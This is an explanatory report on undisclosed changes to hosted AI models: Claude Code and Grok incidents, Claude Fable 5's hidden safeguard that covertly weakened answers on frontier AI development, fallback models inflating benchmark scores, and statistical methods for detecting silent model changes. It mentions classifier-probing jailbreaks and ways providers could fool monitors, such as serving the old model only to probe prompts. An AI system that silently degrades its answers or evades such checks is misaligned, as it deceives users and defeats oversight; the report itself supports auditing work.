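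Anthropic's statements are easiest to defend if they refer only to the model, but the people paying for Claude Code were judging the product built on it. A promise not to impose limits because of demand also doesn't rule out limits for other reasons, such as the hidden safeguards that Anthropic later put into Claude Fable 5.

### Causes, duration and pinned snapshots

The incidents had three kinds of cause: a new instruction, an accident and a deliberate product choice. The Claude Code episode included one of each, so the causes do not divide neatly by company. The last column of the table concerns a developer who sent requests to a fixed version of the model through the provider's own API.

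| Change | Cause | Time in effect | Would the developer have escaped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Instruction | Brief | Probably |
| Grok, May 2025 | Instruction | A few hours | Probably |
| Grok, July 2025 | Accident that loaded old instructions | 16 hours | Probably |
| Claude, routing error | Accident | 30 days | No |
| Claude, corrupted text | Accident | Up to 8 days | No |
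| Claude, compiler fault | Accident | About 10 days | No |
| Claude Code, reasoning effort | Product choice | 34 days | Yes |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Accident | 15 days | Yes |
| Claude Code, brevity | Instruction | 4 days | Yes |

The Grok entries are marked "probably" because xAI attributed the May and July changes to the bot on X and did not mention the API. It fixed them quickly because a reply praising Hitler was obviously wrong. The routing error and the cut in effort made answers somewhat worse but not bizarre, and they lasted about a month. That kind of change is more dangerous for a hospital, because a slightly less careful answer about a medicine is hard to tell from a good one.

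Pinning a snapshot gave no protection against the 2025 faults, which occurred in the systems that ran the model. In 2026 the developer in the table could have avoided the changes by not using Claude Code. Pinning would not have helped, because someone who selected the same fixed model inside Claude Code still received the lower effort, the deletions and the brevity instruction. According to VentureBeat, Claude Code's changelog for April 7 recorded a higher default effort for customers who used their own API keys or reached Claude through other companies' clouds, so medium effort had applied to them too. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other software on Claude. If the hospital's programmers had used it for their chatbot, they could have kept the same model and system prompt and still had a different product in April from the one the pharmacists approved in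 January.

Anthropic's statement that the API was unaffected covers only these three changes. *Incident History*, an unofficial copy of the company's status reports, lists a separate API fault that reduced the quality of some structured outputs, which are answers that must follow a fixed format. The fault lasted almost ten hours and ended on April 23, the day Anthropic published its account of Claude Code.

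## Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards and the outside testers

The faults of August 2025 made Claude's answers worse by accident, but Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, to give certain users worse answers without telling them. After protests, Anthropic made this safeguard visible within two days. Outside testers were already finding that Fable 5's publicly announced safeguards sent some of their questions to a different model.

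Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave Mythos 5 only to a few vetted partners and released Fable 5 to everyone, with extra classifiers to prevent misuse. In its launch post, Anthropic listed three subjects that these classifiers would detect: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). If a request touched on one of them, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it and the user would see a notice.

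### The fourth category

The launch post left out a fourth subject, which Anthropic called frontier LLM development and which covered work such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reprints the original passage from the system card. Anthropic wrote there that the safeguard would be invisible to users and would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on these requests rather than hand them to another model. It would do this through methods such as changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity as it answered, or adding a small set of separately trained weights.

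Anthropic mainly wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It thought the risk had grown because recent models could accelerate their own development, though it was unsure how serious the risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also restrain companies willing to break them.

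The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected roughly 30% of their requests or more. They were probably heavier users than most, which would lower that share. The hospital in the earlier example would almost certainly never have triggered the safeguard, but a group measuring how well Fable 5 does AI research might have triggered it constantly.

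Anthropic had therefore announced the rule but not when it applied the rule to a particular request. Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the announcement was easy to miss, since it took up one paragraph of a 319-page document.

### Inability or intervention

Suppose a tester had given 50 problems in building training software to Fable 5, and it had solved 20. The model might have been unable to solve the other 30, or the safeguard might have weakened some of the answers. Either way, the failed answers would have looked like honest attempts. The name "Fable 5" covered one configuration for most requests and another for requests on this subject, and nothing in a reply showed which one had produced it.

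Repeating the test would probably not have exposed the Fable 5 safeguard, because it depended on the subject of the request, so the same question would tend to trigger it every time. With the routing error of 2025, which did not depend on the subject, the same question might get a good answer in a new session. Comparing results from two dates would not have exposed the safeguard either, because it was in place from the first day. The obvious comparison was with Mythos 5, which had the same weights and fewer safeguards, but few people outside Anthropic had access to it.

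Such a safeguard would make a model look weaker than it was at something safety researchers particularly want to measure. The damage was limited because Anthropic had based its own judgment about AI research on Mythos 5. It reports that outside testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, led to conclusions consistent with its own. Anthropic had also added a footnote to its risk assessment about the alignment of models with the hidden safeguard, and it removed the footnote after the reversal. Evidently the company thought the safeguard could affect its own results too.

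The doubt also extended to requests the safeguard did not affect. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes AI safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable 5 at all because they could not tell whether their projects counted as frontier development. If they got a poor answer on a related subject, they had no way to check whether it came from the safeguard or was an ordinary mistake.

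Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a company can quickly switch this kind of intervention on or off and apply it to very few people, perhaps one political party or a single person. This makes it easier to hide than a change in the model's training. Anthropic disclosed its safeguard, but another company might not.

### The protest and the reversal

Some critics objected to the restriction itself and others to the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, told his followers that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, accepted that Anthropic had the right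 to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology. He objected to a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me", and asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly.

Anthropic soon did what he suggested. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement in which the company apologized for "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card to match on June 11 but kept the restriction on frontier development, which Willison would have preferred it to drop.

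Anthropic also said it hid the safeguards because people can probe visible ones, which therefore have to be robust and take time to develop. Hidden safeguards could be narrower, the company said, which let it release the model quickly with few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

An attacker who sees a notice knows that the attempt has failed and can keep rewording the request until no notice appears. The UK's AI Security Institute had already published a method that improves jailbreaks by checking whether a classifier flags each attempt. To stop such attacks, the provider must also block many requests that merely resemble forbidden ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra zone a "safety margin" and acknowledges that the harmless requests inside it get blocked too. With a hidden safeguard, an attacker has to judge whether an answer is slightly worse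 than it should be, which is much harder to automate.

But if secrecy protects so well, it is odd that Anthropic did not use it in safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful jailbreak would seem more dangerous. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this question, and Anthropic's statement does not answer it. Readers of the essay disagreed about how long the secrecy would have lasted. One expected a well-funded rival to learn the pattern within hours, while another doubted that anyone who had never seen the unrestricted answers could recognize the weakened ones.

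Outsiders could not check the claim that false positives were few either. Users' complaints about visible refusals had helped Anthropic improve earlier classifiers, but users could not report mistakes that were hidden from them. Anthropic could also have widened the safeguard later without their knowing.

Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives with the visible version. One of those readers reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint. The answers were good enough that the reader would not have noticed the switch without the notice. This is a single anecdote, but it supports Anthropic's warning and shows why the notice was useful.

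The visible safeguard is clearly better for testers, even if it interferes more often, because they can count and report the interruptions. Scores collected before the change may reflect answers weakened by the hidden safeguard, and nobody outside Anthropic can identify those answers.

### What testers received

Anthropic handled flagged requests differently in its apps and its API. In the apps, Opus 4.8 answered automatically, and a notice named it. Through the API, Anthropic blocked the request by default and returned a reason, although a developer could choose to have another model answer. If an app user and a tester using the API sent "Fable 5" the same flagged question, the user could therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 and the tester could get no answer.

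*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several independent testers dealt with this. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, let Opus 4.8 answer the flagged questions and counted its answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported separate results for tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. Identifying those tasks in Claude Code required searching the logs, because the program recorded a switch there and not in the answer.

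The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, had a different reason for declining to run its verified evaluation. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

The share of tasks affected varied widely. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the rates in the first four rows below, and the last two come from The Batch's article.

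| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks with a fallback or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Professional work | 2% |
| Intelligence Index | A combination of ten tests | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 9% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks with checkable results | about 35% |
| ProgramBench | Programming | 100% |

Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. The two sets of figures are compatible because benchmarks contain more advanced science and difficult programming than most people's everyday use, and because a session is a different unit from a task. But a tester who relied on the 95% figure would have badly underestimated how often fallbacks occur on benchmarks.

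The subject of a test does not reliably predict its refusal rate either. Endor Labs, a software security company, found no refusals when it had Fable 5 repair 200 security vulnerabilities, but Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all cybersecurity questions. Perhaps the classifiers treated repairs more leniently than other security work. Endor Labs looked for refusals by reading the conversations, so it could have missed a fallback recorded only in a log.

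### Two models in one score

When a second model answers some of the questions, the published score is a weighted average:

S = (1 − f) × A + f × B

Here f is the share of tasks that fell back, A is the first model's success rate on the tasks it kept, and B is the success rate on the tasks that fell back.

In September 2026, Vals AI ran Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, with two Opus models as fallbacks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 85.02%. The run used a fallback on 23 of the 267 tasks, and counting those as failures lowers the score to 79.03%.

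| | Tasks | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 alone | 244 | 211 | 86.5% |
| With a fallback | 23 | 16 | 69.6% |
| All tasks | 267 | 227 | 85.0% |

The fallback rate is 23/267, or 8.6%, and the weighted average is 0.914 × 86.5 + 0.086 × 69.6 = 85.0. Three scores can therefore describe the same run. A developer who sets up the fallbacks can expect about 85.0% on similar work, and one who leaves them off can expect about 79.0%. The 86.5% comes closest to describing Fable 5.1 itself, but it leaves out the flagged tasks, which may have been harder or easier than the rest, so it would be unfair to compare it with another model's score on all 267.

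The choice of score hardly matters when fallbacks are rare. On Vals AI's overall index, Fable 5 scored 75.14% with fallback answers and 74.92% without them. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18% with them, ranking second, and 55.56% without them, ranking 94th.

The difference between those two GPQA scores, 37.6 points, is the share of all the questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so it must have answered at least that share. Fable 5 answered 55.6% correctly, so Opus 4.8 cannot have received more than the remaining 44.4%. About two-fifths of the answers behind a score published under Fable 5's name therefore came from another model. Fable 5's own accuracy on the questions it kept could have been anything from 89% to 100%. The 94th place is also a poor measure of its scientific knowledge, because it mostly reflects refusals.

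On ProgramBench, f is 1, so the formula reduces to B, and any score for Fable 5 with fallbacks would have been a score for Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports scores of 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8 and 84% to 93% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. Those weights can evidently do somewhat better on this test than any Fable 5 customer could have seen.

The figures for Agents' Last Exam are harder to reconcile. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those on which Opus 4.8 took over, for a combined rate of 22.0%. By the formula, about 15% of the tasks must have fallen back, but the reported share is 35%. The testers may have counted refusals separately from completed fallbacks, or weighted the tasks differently. They also compared models on only the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone, where GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%.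 This is probably the best available comparison of the models themselves, though it excludes the subjects that Anthropic considers most dangerous.

### Withdrawal and return

On June 12 a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. The company had announced the visible safeguard for frontier development only a day or so earlier, so people had little time to try it. The public could not repeat or extend the June tests for almost three weeks.

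Fable 5 returned on July 1 under the same name but with a stricter safeguard. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its classifiers, and their report had prompted the order. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. It disclosed that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Flagged requests still went to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Anthropic's post on the return focuses on cybersecurity and does not mention the safeguard for frontier development.

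The June scores now applied to an older configuration. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, tested the model again after its return, and its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* shows where the change mattered.

| | June | After July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Software: connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: diagnosing faults from monitoring data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional services work | 43.6% | 43.3% |

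Almost all of the loss was in debugging, as Anthropic's warning suggested. Mercor attributes it to the new classifier, which is the most likely cause, but the loss is surprisingly large. Fable 5 had led Opus 4.8 by about 20 points on the software benchmark overall, and it lost about 10. If the tasks that moved to Opus 4.8 scored that model's average, about half of all tasks would have had to move. Interrupting a task partway through may lower scores more than this estimate assumes, or something else may also have changed. A count of fallbacks to Opus 4.8 would help settle this.

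A company that chose Fable 5 in June to diagnose faults in its software would have needed to test it again in July. A company that used it for professional services work could have kept relying on its June result, but it would have needed Mercor's figures or a new test of its own to know that.

### Later tests of AI research

In September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallbacks still produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens across its index. This figure is not directly comparable with the 8% from June, which was a share of tasks. A long task can include just one short fallback, so the share of tasks can be higher than the share of tokens.

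The fallback model had also changed, and flagged requests to Fable 5.1 could now go to Opus 4.8 or the newer Opus 5. In the apps, Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 was to fall back to the most recent Opus model, so the fallback works like an alias. A new Opus release can therefore raise or lower Fable 5's combined score without any change to Fable 5.

This matters most for tests of AI research, the subject of the original dispute. On September 4, Vals AI ranked Fable 5.1 first on a five-task benchmark of language model development, with 35.03%, and Opus 5 second, with 32.10%. Three days earlier, it had reported using Opus 5 as one of Fable 5.1's fallbacks on its other tests. If it did the same on this benchmark, Opus 5 may have produced some of the answers credited to Fable 5.1.

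*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a study by Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The best result was 15% of the human method's gain. The task resembles the work that Anthropic's fourth safeguard covers. Anthropic intended the classifier to leave most AI research unaffected, so Fable 5 might complete such a task with no fallbacks. But if the classifier flagged some requests, the score would reflect both Fable 5 and an Opus model. Readers need the fallback count to know whether a score on such a task measures Fable 5 alone.

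The same question matters less for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR gave people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final performance after about 4.4 hours. METR was measuring how much the service helped people, which would have included any fallbacks. The result can describe what a customer gained at the time even if another Opus model produced some of the responses, but it might not hold after Anthropic adjusts the classifiers again.

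## Detecting changes from outside

Mercor knew to test Fable 5 again in July 2026 because Anthropic had announced the new classifier. When a provider announces nothing, outsiders can find a change only by sending the same requests again and comparing the answers. Ordinary benchmarks make this expensive. According to Chauvin and colleagues, DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own method costs about 14 cents a year for each endpoint (one model at one provider).

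Their method and most of its alternatives are two-sample tests. Let P be the probability of each possible answer to each prompt at one time, and let Q be the same distribution at a later time. The tester wants to know whether P = Q but has only samples from each. The test measures how far apart the samples are, then calculates the p-value, which is how often a gap at least that large would appear if nothing had changed. A p-value below a limit chosen in advance, often 5%, counts as evidence of a change. A higher one does not prove that P and Q are equal, because the samples may have been too small or the prompts may have missed the difference.

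### Logprob tracking

Along with each token, some APIs return the logprobs of the most likely candidates. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, so 61% corresponds to about −0.5 and 20% to about −1.6. A tester can get these probabilities from the logprobs instead of estimating them from many sampled outputs, and so needs far fewer requests to detect a change.

Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x" and ask for a single token of output with its logprobs. The values vary slightly between identical requests because of the rounding effects described earlier, so the researchers repeat the request N times and average the values for each candidate. Providers return only the top 5 to 20 candidates. If a candidate is missing from one reply, the researchers give it the lowest logprob in that reply, since its real value can't be higher. They do the same at the later time and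 calculate

S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

where a_i and b_i are the average logprobs of candidate i at the two times, and n is the number of different candidates that appeared at either time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor sends four requests in January and four in June, and that three candidates appear.

| Candidate | January average | June average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
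| "It" | −1.60 | −1.30 | 0.30 |
| "X" | −2.50 | −2.40 | 0.10 |

The differences add up to 0.60, so S = 0.60/3 = 0.20. To see whether chance could explain this, the monitor pools the eight replies, ignoring their dates, and divides them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. If the individual logprobs stay within 0.02 of their averages, only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give an S as large as 0.20. Every other division mixes January and June replies and gives an S of about 0.10 or less. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 3%. With more requests, there are too many divisions to try them all, so the researchers try a random selection.

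Fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its output probabilities even on unrelated prompts. The prompt "x" could therefore reveal a change in how the model discusses medicines.

### Results on deliberately altered models

To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 variants of a model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 examples, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some of the weights. They applied it to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants. They then tested how well each method distinguished the variants from the originals, using ten answers per prompt from each model.

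| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Knowledge test of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a pair of samples from different models than to a pair from the same model. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The costs assume one round of requests every hour, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

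The algebra test came close to logprob tracking overall, and their intervals overlap, so the clearest advantage of tracking is its lower price. Tracking was also much more sensitive to some small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra test reliably detected deletions only when they reached one weight in 16, and the comparison of answers only when they reached half. Prompts longer than "x" raised the AUC by only about 0.01.

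All three methods were poor at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one of the models, a single step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. A provider could make a slight adjustment this way without being noticed. The leading hosted models are also far larger than any in the benchmark, so its AUC figures may not apply to them.

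### Four months of hourly requests

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 commercial endpoints at ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They sent the prompt "x" to each endpoint every hour, collected more than 1.7 million replies and kept comparing the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, hourly testing would produce about 438 false alarms a year on an unchanged endpoint, so it needs a much stricter limit. The researchers reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the candidates' probabilities rose or fell by a typical factor of 2.7, so the S of 0.20 in the example would not have counted. The field study was therefore much less sensitive than the laboratory tests and must have missed many small changes if there were any. Because it compared only adjacent days, it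 could also have missed gradual changes.

Even so, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. An endpoint-year in the table is one endpoint tracked for one year.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
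| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the study's time went to companies that host them. Per endpoint-year, those companies still had about 1.1 changes, against 0.3 for OpenAI, Azure and xAI combined. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it unchanged, but a company that hosts one can still change the number format, software or hardware used to run it.

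OpenAI's own endpoints showed no changes; at the average rate for all providers, they would have shown about six. This fits the company's 2023 promise not to change pinned snapshots in ways that affect their outputs. But 6.9 endpoint-years without an alarm is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 large changes per endpoint per year, and smaller changes would not have set off the alarm. One of the two suspected changes at Microsoft's Azure was on an OpenAI model, GPT-4o.

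Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 detected changes were real, though random fluctuation is unlikely to pass such a strict threshold. In June and July 2025, the researchers wrote to some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 may have been trivial. At Chutes, for example, the probabilities once stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, which probably means someone had adjusted the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Two other changes each appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so the number of separate events may be 35.

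The method also works on only part of the market. Of 710 endpoints that answered through OpenRouter, 164 (23%) returned logprobs, and the ten providers in the study did not include Anthropic or Google. Even a small disclosure from providers could help outside testers. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee examined a related problem, whether a service runs a descendant of a known model. They found that one logprob per token was enough to screen for descendants, but not to identify which descendant the service was running.

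### Comparing the text of answers

Where an API returns no logprobs, testers have to work from text. Later researchers usually take as their baseline the test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed at Stanford. They collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from each of two sources. Every prompt asks the model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article. They then count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. If k(y, y′) is this count, their statistic is

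MMD = average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 × average k(p, q)

where p and p′ are answers from the first source and q and q′ are answers from the second. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 20 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 17. The statistic is then 20 + 20 − 34 = 6, while two identical models would give about zero. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Shuffling the answers between the two groups gives a p-value, as in logprob tracking.

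In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected about three-quarters of real differences, such as weights stored with fewer digits or hidden watermarks in the text. It always detected when a model had been replaced by one from another family. It was weakest at distinguishing between two fairly precise number formats, and it scored 0.670 on TinyChange. Text comparison is therefore better at detecting a substituted model or a large cut in numerical precision than at detecting light fine-tuning.

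The two sets of answers can come from the same endpoint on two dates, or from a host and a trusted copy of the model it claims to offer. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints at nine companies with the Llama weights that Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from the published weights, including all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon and two at Groq. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Gao's coauthor Liang is a cofounder of Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that the company did not see the results before publication.

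Two services can run the same weights and still produce different output distributions. When asked to continue a passage about a book, the original Llama model gave varied details of the book's publication, while all three of Perplexity's sample answers named St. Martin's Press and 1988. Perplexity may have been running the right model with a setting that made its answers less random. The size of the difference between distributions is also an imperfect guide to quality. On programming problems, it accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services.

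For a closed model, a tester can use the official API as the trusted source for comparison. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one service, answers from the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful, because the result covers only the prompts in the sample.

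### Prompts with two tied answers

Text comparison would suit continuous monitoring better if it took fewer requests. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) reduce the number by using "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens have almost equal probability.

The temperature formula given earlier explains why such prompts are sensitive. If one of two tied candidates gains 0.05 in score, its probability at temperature 1 rises from 50% to 51%, and a tester would need thousands of answers to notice. At temperature 0.01, the same gain raises it from 50% to 99%, and a handful of answers would be enough. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become ever easier to detect if the top candidates are tied and ever harder if one candidate leads.

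Exact ties between the top tokens are fairly common because computers have limited precision; with exact arithmetic, they would almost never occur. The researchers send random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce different answers, called border inputs. They found at least one on 102 of 131 endpoints. For each border input they use, they record 50 answers as a reference and then ask three more times at every check. If two tokens are evenly matched, all three answers will be identical by chance a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for five such prompts in the same check is about 0.1%.

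On an extended version of TinyChange, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The test by Gao and colleagues, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61 at about the same cost. The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. In the entry for January 29, 2026, the company reported that it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Requests under the old name still worked, so a customer who missed the entry could have kept relying on tests of the replaced model.

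Border inputs are specific to one model, so the monitor has to search for new ones after a change. The method also needs to see the first token the model writes. It failed on two OpenAI open-weight models hosted by Amazon because some services hide a reasoning model's early steps. It also needs control of the temperature, which customers of GPT-6 Astra do not have. The cheapest methods therefore work least well on some of the most advanced models.

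*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which avoids the search by giving every endpoint the same fixed prompts. At each check, it makes 800 short requests, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their content, and measures the distance between the new and old sets. It adds up the evidence over successive checks, so it can test every few hours without constant false alarms. In trials on a model the researchers controlled, it detected a different model, number format or serving program at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

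In December 2025 the monitor raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed, a rare case of a provider explaining an alarm. The month before, nearly every check of the Kimi K2 model at another host, DeepInfra, had found a change, while the same model at its developer, Moonshot, had stayed stable throughout. This somewhat strengthens the doubt about the delusion audit of October 2025, which accessed its simulated user, also a version of Kimi K2, through OpenRouter.

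### Providers that want to hide a change

A provider could easily recognize hourly requests for one token in reply to "x" and keep the old model running for those requests alone, or store the old logprobs and return them. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this but think that inconsistencies elsewhere might expose the deception, and that being caught would hurt a provider more than an undisclosed update would. A provider can also make monitoring harder without deceiving anyone. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. This ruled out the cheapest form of tracking through OpenRouter, but there is no evidence that OpenAI intended that.

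*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to catch dishonest providers. The tester sends each prompt only once and uses prompts that look like ordinary users' questions, so the provider has no obvious pattern to look for. For each question, the tester collects one answer from the API and many from a trusted copy of the model. The tester scores every answer by how likely the copy would be to choose its tokens, then ranks the API's answer among the copy's. If the models are the same, the ranks over many questions should be spread evenly. If too many fall near one end, the API is probably serving a different model.

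In the researchers' trials, this method was better than the test by Gao and colleagues at detecting a provider that used a cheaper version for only some requests. It also detected models with hidden fine-tuning or a hidden system prompt that encouraged harmful answers. But the tester needs the model's weights and enough computing power to run them, so nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could use it on GPT-6 or Claude.

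Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. They tested several kinds of audit against providers that deliberately substitute models, and they call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". They argue that text comparisons need too many requests and miss subtle substitutions, and that methods based on logprobs fail because logprobs vary naturally on commercial systems.

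Their second point is compatible with the success of logprob tracking because the two groups asked different questions. Cai and colleagues wanted to know whether a service runs the model it advertises. To check that with logprobs, a tester has to compare the service with a reference copy, usually on other hardware, where the values may differ even if the model is right. Logprob tracking compares an endpoint's logprobs with its own earlier ones and averages out random variation. It can't detect a provider that has served a cheaper model since the first day, because nothing changes. It also can't distinguish a new model from a new chip, so the warning about substitution audits still applies.

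Cai and colleagues propose trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can certify what software ran inside them. A provider could use one to prove which weights produced an answer. Mathematical proofs could do the same without special hardware, but Chauvin and colleagues note that they take several minutes to produce even for a model of 13 billion parameters. Both methods require the provider's cooperation, so they would help an honest provider show that it had kept its word, but outsiders could not use them to investigate a provider that refused.

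### Incidents that these tests would have missed

Several incidents in earlier sections would have escaped all of these methods, even though nobody was trying to evade detection. A prompt such as "x" or a fragment of Wikipedia would not have triggered Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard or ChatGPT's rule for people in distress, and a monitor connected to the API would not have detected the 2026 changes to Claude Code.

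Faults that affect a small share of requests are also hard to detect. In early August 2025, Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. If someone had tracked the model with 24 requests a day, there would have been about an 82% chance that none of a day's requests went to the wrong servers. Even in the worst hour, when the error affected 16% of requests, S would have risen above 1.0 only if the misrouted replies' logprobs differed from normal by more than six on average.

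The compiler fault from the same month arose after the model had computed its probabilities, so a monitor that read only logprobs could have found nothing wrong while users received bad answers. Comparing the text might have caught the fault. Retraining is the kind of change that logprob tracking detects best, so it should have detected the October 2025 update to gpt-5-chat-latest if that endpoint returned logprobs. But it could not have shown that the model had become better at helping people in distress.

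### Measuring whether behavior became worse

An alarm from any of these monitors shows only that something has changed, so the hospital in the earlier example would still need to find out whether its chatbot had become less safe. Testing accuracy or conduct directly is more useful for that purpose. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler et al., 2026) presents a statistical test for models that engineers have altered to run more efficiently. It can distinguish an accuracy loss as small as 0.3% from chance variation. Such tests need questions with known answers, and they miss changes the questions do not cover.

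Refusals and attitudes are harder to score than accuracy. Kaplan developed his instrument for this problem in October 2026. It has three sets of questions. Two contain 30 questions each, in six wordings, on whether the model seeks more power or resources than its task needs and whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The third has 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. Another language model labels the answers, and the score is the percentage it labels acceptable.

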